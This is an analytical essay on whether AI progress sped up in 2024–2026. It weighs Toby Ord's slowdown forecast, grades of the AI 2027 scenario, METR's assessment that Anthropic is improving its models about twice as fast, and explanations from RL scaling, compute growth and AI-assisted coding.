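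In February 2026, a reader asked Ord whether steady progress through the end of the year would be evidence of a new source of growth. He answered in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that he expected "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much". He thought companies could still increase the computing power used for RL about tenfold before it matched that used for pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that.

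No slowdown had appeared on the ECI by September. The best score rose by about 13 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and by about 16 points a year from then until GPT-6 Astra. Ord had allowed for a very slight slowdown, so his forecast was only slightly off. His main prediction in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* was "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", which it is too early to judge.

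Ord also warned that time horizons could keep rising simply because companies spend more on each task. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* summarises his case that higher spending explains much of the progress on agent benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, and that his estimate for RL rests on little data. Both could be right, since the newest abilities can become more expensive while last year's become cheap. A fair test of Ord's prediction would therefore fix the budget for each problem, as FrontierMath Erdős does with its limit of $300.

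Money could run short before anything else does. Marcus (2026) makes a mainly financial argument in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November. He allows that "there is an argument that things are improving" but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He also admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected. Three days later, in *Game over, man?*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble appeared to have burst, pointing to falling technology shares and AI companies that still struggle to make a profit.

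Stanford's panel similarly wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way". A company can lose money on a model that is much better than its last one, so neither profits nor share prices measure the pace of progress. But if investors stopped paying for more computing power, progress could slow for the reason Ord gives, and perhaps sooner.

### Scoring the fast forecasts

Forecasts of very rapid progress need the same scrutiny. The best known is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented this as roughly an 80th-percentile case, faster than most of the scenario's authors expected.

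Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of those authors, graded its predictions for 2025. A grade of 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 50% means half as fast. Overall, they put the pace at about 65%. The table shows some of the results.

| Prediction | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
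| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall grade depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging all 15 numerical predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which mostly grew as expected. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, and the authors preferred this method. The grade for the 80% time horizon depends on which forecast they use, because the curve originally published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as that curve predicted, but 104% as fast as predicted by a curve that the authors' model actually produced.

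The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the rest of the scenario. One of the graders explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that the grade was low mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up was in April 2025, when the scenario begins.

The grade later rose to about 75% in a July 2026 note, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90% in August. At 80%, the middle of that range, AI would have covered about 13.2 months of the scenario by mid-August 2026, up from 5.9 at the end of 2025. That is 7.3 months of the scenario in seven and a half months, almost the scenario's full speed. But the July note attributes the higher grade to more data, so the increase may partly be a correction of the first grade instead of a sign of faster progress.

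Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved more than the grades. He predicts the date of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. During 2025, his group's forecasts moved later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved his median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Eli Lifland, from the same group, had a median in August of January 2030, more than two years later than Kokotajlo's.

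Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts again after METR's report on Anthropic. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) calculates that, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of AI 2027 on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. By the standard applied to the sceptics, that would be a serious underestimate. They now think AI that can replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The revision relies heavily on one report, and Anthropic redacted the report's most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

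Others who take rapid progress seriously are more cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. Naam compares the original scenario with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks and finds that the gap widened from June to October 2026. This is consistent with the improved grades, which rely partly on benchmarks, revenue and computing power.

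Another forecast of fast progress, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of the essay's main predictions to be on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade.

The most important fast forecasts concern 2027, the same year for which Ord forecasts a slowdown. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and Ord excludes gains that companies buy by spending more on each task. Either side could therefore explain away a miss unless they agree in advance on what counts as a deliberate slowdown and how much spending to allow per task.

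## Did a second acceleration begin in late 2025?

Anthropic's models have probably improved faster since about October 2025 than before, perhaps twice as fast. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it. The best public scores across all companies rose only slightly faster during 2026 than before, and that change could be noise.

### The view from spring 2026

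In the spring, the case for a second acceleration depended largely on Claude Mythos Preview. Todd estimated from the AECI that Anthropic had made about six months of progress in two, and he considered four explanations:

1. The score was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up in areas where it had lagged.
2. Anthropic had increased its training compute, the computing power used to train a model, by an unusually large amount. Mythos Preview's price was about five times higher, which suggested a model about five times larger. The company could not keep making increases of that size.
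3. The model had learned general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting its own mistakes, which would make progress on such tasks faster and faster.
4. AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could now progress about three times as fast.

Todd found the first two most plausible. In Anthropic's surveys, the median researcher reported being twice as productive with Opus 4.6, and the average reported gain with Mythos Preview was fourfold. But Greenblatt thought the true gain from Mythos Preview was around 1.6-fold. Because research depends on computing power as well, Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The researchers who built Mythos Preview had also relied mostly on weaker models.

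Todd named several results that would help settle the question. If the AECI estimate for Mythos Preview was accurate, the model's 80% time horizon should be about six hours. METR put it at four. That is still four times the one hour Todd gave for Opus 4.6, but the 80% horizon had grown slowly in 2025 and may have been catching up. Todd also wanted to see whether the next big releases would beat the trend on the public ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Claude Fable 5 in June set records, but both scored close to Epoch AI's trend line. By summer, the public evidence was still compatible with an unchanged pace.

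### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR could look further because Anthropic let it examine internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

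Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes the benchmark scores of unreleased models, measures of how efficiently models learned during pretraining and RL, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and surveys of staff. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) says in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so its conclusions depend on the accuracy of the company's records.

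Anthropic could also remove any non-public information before publication. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Reading the redacted pages might therefore not settle the question.

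METR disclosed two possible influences on its judgement. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### What the factor of 1.9 measures

METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, a judgement that also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the team agreed with this judgement, but some did not, and METR said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

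dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads METR's chart as showing that the AECI has risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025. A ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. In April, Anthropic estimated the faster pace at 28.8 or 67.4, depending on where it placed the bend. After another half a year and several more models, the lower estimate still fits the data well, while the higher one is far too steep. The faster pace is therefore much less likely to depend on Mythos Preview alone, although this isn't a clean test of a forecast, because METR's line includes the models that Anthropic used in April.

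The unreleased models are the most important evidence here. The Indian Express reports that METR knew them by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump in April and Anthropic had then returned to 15 points a year, Anthropic's best score would have risen by about 7.5 points in the next six months, compared with 14.5 points at a rate of 29 points a year. An error of a point or two in one model's score is too small to obscure that seven-point difference.

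The choice of dates can distort the comparison, however. METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could start using them. A chart that mixed these dates with public models' launch dates, which come later than internal access, would understate how long the newest progress took. If that error shortened the latest year by one month, a true ratio of about 1.75 would appear as 1.9.

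The 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the form of the statistical model. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 means the past year brought about 13 months of progress at the old pace, while 2.9 means it brought almost three years.

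This assumption strongly affects how large a gain in ability a given rise in score represents. Under the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, a rise from 90% to 95% on a benchmark counts as 1.8 times as large a gain in ability as a rise from 40% to 50%. If the difficulty of the questions follows a bell curve, the ratio is only 1.4. If extremely easy and extremely hard questions are common (a Cauchy distribution), it is about ten. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with the newest models near the top of many of them, so the assumption most affects the part of the line where the acceleration appears.

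METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making the later rise look too large, or rival companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, making their scores a poorer guide. If the first explanation is right, the change at Anthropic was probably closer to 1.4 than to 1.9.

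The unusually slow start that METR warns of would have a similar effect. If the company's normal pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, a current pace of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast.

Other errors could make the true acceleration larger. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of part of the assessment, includes METR's warning that the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects. But the index consists mainly of tasks that software or a language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speed-up might not extend to messier work. Naam points out that Anthropic could allow a rough check by releasing data on its real research work as detailed as OpenAI's, but has not done so.

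### A jump as well as a steeper line

The rise on the AECI may combine a one-off jump with a smaller increase in pace. dprkay redrew METR's chart with different groups of models and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data quite well. If AI caused the faster pace, the change should come after a delay, while researchers learn to use a new model and train its successor. Allowing for this by starting the steeper line ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview raises the ratio only slightly, to 1.69.

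A jump is plausible because Mythos Preview belonged to a class of models larger than Opus. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which is evidence that Todd's second explanation does not account for the whole change. But a company whose total computing power grows steadily can still use an unusually large share of it on one model, and the next models might then score lower.

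When dprkay leaves out the Mythos class, the line for the remaining, smaller models rises by 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos models rise by 27 to 29. The two rates can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. Anthropic may have used Mythos to help train the smaller models, which would have let them catch up quickly. In that case, their faster rise is temporary and a poor guide to the company's long-run pace.

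The new models may also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date as a public model and score within 1.7 points of it. dprkay infers that the two models in each pair share the same pretraining. If so, an unusually good pretraining run would raise both scores, and counting them separately would make the steeper line look more certain than it is. dprkay also notes that the error bars are large enough for the apparent change to be noise, but still thinks METR is probably right that the pace has about doubled.

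### When did AI begin to matter?

AI probably did not start the acceleration. The models Anthropic released in late 2025 came from earlier work, done when researchers had much weaker AI tools. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role then. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and another of the 11 researchers METR quotes put it in the top two. A third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the words "redacted non-AI factor".

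METR believed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It called this a guess, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace.

These claims are hard to reconcile with a constant pace since October 2025. If AI's contribution grew during the year while the overall pace stayed the same, the other causes must have weakened at about the same rate. The simpler possibility is that the pace rose too. dprkay favours this explanation, putting the ratio at about 1.5 for much of 2026 and at about 2 only recently. METR also says its estimate could be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have increased further.

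Staff opinion is a poor way to choose between these accounts. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, employees said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for the computing power to run them.

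### What Anthropic said about its own pace

In May, before it began the eleven-week assessment, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. METR objected that Anthropic's survey had too few respondents, coarse questions and a framing that could affect the answers. It also thought the argument neglected the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do the research entirely by itself.

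The next risk report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. It disclosed the existence of Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found noticeably less conviction behind that rating, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated.

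METR also read a private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from other figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a ratio of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

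KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public statement was compatible with Anthropic's private estimate, but "significantly faster, though not twice as fast" could describe a ratio of 1.3 as easily as one of 1.97, so readers could not tell that Anthropic's own figure was so close to two.

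The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

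Cotra's conclusion is less certain because the policy compares progress with Anthropic's fastest sustained rate, whereas METR's figure of 1.9 is relative to the company's average pace before October 2025. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace than that average for part of the earlier period, the policy requires a higher current pace, and 1.9 times the average would fall further short of it. However, the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so if Anthropic foresees crossing the threshold, it need not wait for the measurement.

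METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious than Cotra. METR agrees with Anthropic that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Model 3 and Model 4 were still unfinished then, so later evidence from them can't show that Anthropic should have known in July about the full acceleration.

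Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gave a figure of at least 1.5 times. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR explained that its own estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Newer models raise the estimate only if they score above the earlier trend, so these models beat the pace implied by the Haiku card. Either progress was still speeding up or their scores were too high. However, METR's interval is so wide that 1.7 and 1.9 are not clearly different.

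Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his full statement, in which he promised that Anthropic would publish a report in the coming weeks on its own analysis of its pace.

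His argument is a good reason to withhold a description of new training methods, but a weaker reason to withhold a single index of Anthropic's overall progress. A rival could learn from the index how fast Anthropic was moving, but not what methods it was using. METR's list of redactions includes intermediate measures of both kinds, and outsiders can't judge how much of the list needed to stay secret.

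### Did each company speed up once?

The main rival explanation comes from nostalgebraist, who thinks OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, when they scaled up RL on reasoning. On this view, Anthropic's change in late 2025 was the same one OpenAI had gone through about a year earlier.

The public scores fit this account fairly well. On the public ECI, Anthropic's models gained about 22 points a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, 1.8 times their earlier pace. Outsiders can therefore find almost the same acceleration as METR did, without private data. The acceleration is also about the size one would expect from RL, since Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models.

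The timing is less convincing. Anthropic released its first model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's date for the acceleration. The explanation works only if Anthropic did relatively little RL for that model and much more for those that followed. That is possible, but companies don't publish how they divide their computing power, so outsiders can't confirm it.

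METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule out a late increase in RL either. A company could do ten times as much RL without using more total compute by raising RL's share from 5% to 50%. METR had figures for training compute in separate areas, so it may have checked for such a shift, but the public version doesn't include the result. METR thinks other causes mattered in late 2025, and late RL could be one of them, though the redacted non-AI factor could be something else.

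Both explanations can be right, each for different months. Anthropic may have sped up in late 2025 through RL and kept up the faster pace in 2026 because AI was helping its researchers. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens next.

| What to look for | If AI is speeding up research | If Anthropic was late to RL |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace in 2027 | Stays high or rises further | Falls towards the pace of other companies |
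| OpenAI and Google | Speed up again as their researchers use better AI | Don't speed up a second time |
| Best public score from any company | Rises clearly faster than about 15 points a year | Keeps rising at about 15 points a year |
| Anthropic's largest gains | Appear in pretraining as well as RL | Are mostly in skills that RL trains |

The late-RL account also suggests that the faster pace can't last, because RL can't keep growing quickly once it uses most of a company's computing power. For this reason, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* forecast that the pace would probably fall in 2026 or 2027. dprkay thinks RL's share of training compute is now very high and may be impossible to double again. If Anthropic started scaling up RL a year after OpenAI, it should also reach this limit later, unless it scaled up more quickly.

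OpenAI's record so far gives some support to the late-RL account. Its best public score rose by 17 points in the year to GPT-6 Astra's release, compared with 21 points the year before, and so shows no sign of a second acceleration. But OpenAI's researchers may have had less help from AI than Anthropic's. OpenAI also has unreleased models, so its public scores can't exclude a recent change like the one METR found partly in Anthropic's unreleased models.

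Anthropic's own record is harder for nostalgebraist to explain as catching up. Catching up should end when a company reaches the lead, and Claude Fable 5 led the public index by June 2026. Models 3 and 4 finished training afterwards and continued along the steeper AECI line. But four more months is a short time, and a company that scaled up RL late could keep its faster pace for a while after catching up.

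### The public frontier

If the pace had doubled again across the whole frontier, the change would be easy to see in the best public scores. The top ECI score rose by about 14 points a year from GPT-5, in August 2025, to GPT-5.4 Pro about seven months later. It then rose by about 18 points a year until GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The second rate is 1.3 times the first, far less than the near doubling that Epoch AI found in 2024.

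Even this small difference depends on the score of the middle model, GPT-5.4 Pro. If its true score is one point higher, both rates are about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's revisions have changed recent models' scores by more than one point, so the next edition of the index could remove the increase or enlarge it.

If the trend line for the reasoning models changes slope in October 2025, the date METR uses, it is 1.36 times as steep afterwards as before. This is close to METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers, but both calculations use many of the same models and similar benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Both results are compatible with a real but modest acceleration of the frontier, with Anthropic's larger change accounting for only part of it.

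Anthropic's future public models will offer a clearer test, because the two explanations predict different scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. By June 2027, Anthropic's best public model should score about 184 if the company keeps gaining 22 points a year, or about 177 if it falls back to 15 points a year, which is about the pace of the whole frontier. That seven-point gap is several times the usual error in a single model's score, so it should be visible even after some revision of the index.

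## What could have made progress faster, and would it last?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the best explanation for the speed-up in 2024, but its effect may not last. Computing power grew quickly but fairly steadily, so it can't explain a lasting change of pace on its own. AI's help with AI research came too late to matter in 2024, though it may explain part of Anthropic's acceleration in 2026.

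Knowing a cause makes a trend break more credible. Epoch AI found a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favor of a bend in 2024. Someone who began at four to one against the bend would then be 59% confident in it. Someone who knew that companies had just found a powerful new training method might start at even odds, and would then be 85% confident.

The cause also affects how long the faster pace should last. If companies are increasing something that has a limit, the pace should fall when they reach it. If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, the pace could keep rising.

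### How RL raises scores

RL trains a model to reason more accurately. It also teaches the model to make good use of longer reasoning, which takes more computing power every time someone uses the model.

Ord separates these effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model it was probably built on. When both models wrote answers of the same length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from reasoning for about 30 times as long.

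His estimate of how well RL scales comes from two charts OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, letting the model use 100 times as much computing power to answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much computing power for RL.

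At first, RL needed little compute for the gains it produced. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, OpenAI achieved o1's large gains over GPT-4o without using much more training compute. Progress could therefore speed up in 2024 even if total training compute kept growing at its old rate.

### Why the early gains were cheap

Suppose pretraining a model takes 100 units of computing power and RL takes one. The table shows the total if the company increases RL tenfold at each step and leaves pretraining unchanged.

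| Units for RL | Total units | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09-fold |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5-fold |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2-fold |

Ord estimates that each tenfold increase in RL compute improves a model about as much as letting it reason for three times as long. The first increase takes 9% more training compute, but the last takes about nine times as much for the same gain. He thinks that by November 2025 companies had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million.

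xAI may have reached the expensive part first. In July 2025 it showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used as much computing power for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

RL compute would also grow more slowly once it made up most of a company's training compute, because it could then grow only as fast as the total. In May 2025, Epoch AI thought this could happen within about a year. Its *How far can reasoning models scale?* notes that o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1 and came out four months later. If total training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. If each tenfold increase still brings the same gain, RL's contribution to the pace of progress would fall by about three-quarters.

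Models would keep the gains from a temporary speedup. If the time horizon doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then went back to doubling every seven months, it would remain about 11 times as long as on the old trend. The fast period would look like a trend break while it lasted, but years later it would look more like a one-off jump spread over two years.

### Did the slowdown arrive in 2026?

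Some forecasts in early 2026 predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months by the end of that year or during 2027. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports a much faster forecast from Cotra, who thought it not unreasonable to expect AI to do tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, a doubling time of 110 days would lead to roughly that length by the end of the year.

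GPT-6 Astra, released in September, provides a rough check on the doubling time. Starting from Opus 4.6, a seven-month doubling time predicts a horizon of about 24 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and a 110-day doubling time predicts about 45 hours. Starting from GPT-5.2, which had a horizon of about six hours in December 2025, the predictions are 14 and 32 hours. The Information reported a horizon of about a work week, or 40 hours, which is closer to the faster prediction in both cases. METR changed its tasks in between, so this comparison can't establish the exact doubling time.

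Growth in the ECI hadn't slowed either. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, still describes the frontier since September 2024 as a straight line rising by 14 points a year.

Progress may have sped up because RL became more efficient. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which a newer RL method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same proportional increase in computing power. The experiment was far smaller than o1's training, so the advantage may not hold at that scale. Epoch AI also thinks companies have probably built better and more varied tasks for models to practise on.

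Longer reasoning has also become cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million to reach a similar score, at about a third of the cost. These savings help companies afford further gains, though the most capable models can still be expensive to run.

Alternatively, RL may have slowed down, but larger pretraining runs or AI's help with research made up for it. A slowdown could also be hard to see. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord says that RL's focus on checkable tasks has made benchmarks less representative of other abilities. The 2026 scores are therefore evidence against an early ceiling on benchmark progress, but they don't show whether progress on other work slowed.

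### More computing power, at much the same rate

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold (Epoch AI). This growth can sustain steady progress, but it makes progress faster only if the growth rate rises or each increase in compute starts to bring a larger gain.

A six-year average could hide a temporary change. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies may have used chips bought during the 2023 surge to train models they released in 2024. But the ECI's faster pace continued for two years after growth in chip sales slowed, so the surge is a poor explanation for a lasting change.

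There is also no good evidence that training compute grew faster in late 2025, and METR is confident that faster compute growth did not cause Anthropic's acceleration.

Fivefold growth will also be hard to maintain. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while each dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much chip performance as the year before. If costs keep rising at that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run would have to spend about $43 billion on one three years later.

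Companies have also lengthened training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, and that companies will reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Companies could avoid this slowdown by using more chips at once.

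OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* predicts that this will become harder as the top companies' share of the total grows. If their training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do, instead of fivefold, progress on the ECI would slow from 14 points a year to 8. This assumes that each doubling of training compute brings the same gain and that nothing else contributes. Better algorithms could keep the pace higher.

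The largest data centres take about two years to build, so a slowdown should come with some warning. The largest known site has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta to have one equivalent to 3.7 million by January 2028, a 2.5-fold increase in about 14 months. Companies can also spread training over several sites.

### Why faster coding isn't equally faster research

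AI could do little AI research in 2024, when GPT-4o's time horizon was under ten minutes. By early 2026, the best models had horizons of several hours. Clark points out that many tasks in AI research, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person only a few hours.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. That doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding and 20 reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the same work takes 2.5 + 20 = 22.5 hours, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the speed.

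This limit is called Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has reached the limit, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code implies. If every project needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, researchers in this example could finish at most twice as many projects, and so would write at most twice as much code. Since they wrote eight times as much, the extra code must be replacing some of the other work, if it is as useful as the old code. For instance, a researcher might test several ideas instead of spending a day choosing one.

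In Kwa's simplest model, a researcher's output rises by a factor of *M*^β, where *M* is the factor by which the amount of code increases and β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises 2.83-fold. The answer hardly depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily code can replace other work.

| How easily code replaces other work | Increase in coding speed | Time now spent coding | Increase in researcher output |
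|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 23.3-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

When code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers move most of their time to that other work, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast. When code is a good replacement, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller increase in speed is enough.

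The limited supply of chips for experiments is a second bottleneck. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to researcher output raised to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, multiplying output by 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. The table also applies both steps to the earlier figures for merged code.

| Quarter | Increase in merged code | Increase in researcher output | Increase in research pace |
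|---|---|---|---|
| Last of 2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| First of 2026 | 5.8-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Second of 2026 | 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |

If these figures are right, AI's contribution grew over several quarters. That fits METR's judgement that AI accounted for most of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026 but probably didn't start it. It also fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace, because by Greenblatt's formula, researchers must produce 3.5 times as much to double the pace.

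### How much of the extra code is useful?

Kwa's best guess for researcher output is a 2.5-fold rise, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Others at METR disagree with him about how much can be learned from the code figures. They mainly doubt whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, figures from ten developers suggest that they wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI inflates line counts at Anthropic by a factor of 1.83, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate for researcher output falls to about twofold.

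Researchers also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's first trial, suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that about half of it might have very little value. Useful code would then have risen only about 2.5-fold, and he thinks the argument would no longer hold. By Kwa's formulas, researchers would then produce 1.6 times as much and research would be 1.3 times as fast.

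Kwa replies that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, so wordiness can't explain most of the later rise to eightfold. His reply works well for wordiness but less well for low-value code, which people may write more of as code gets easier to write. On the other hand, he assumed that AI helps only with code. If it also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, his estimate for researcher output would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

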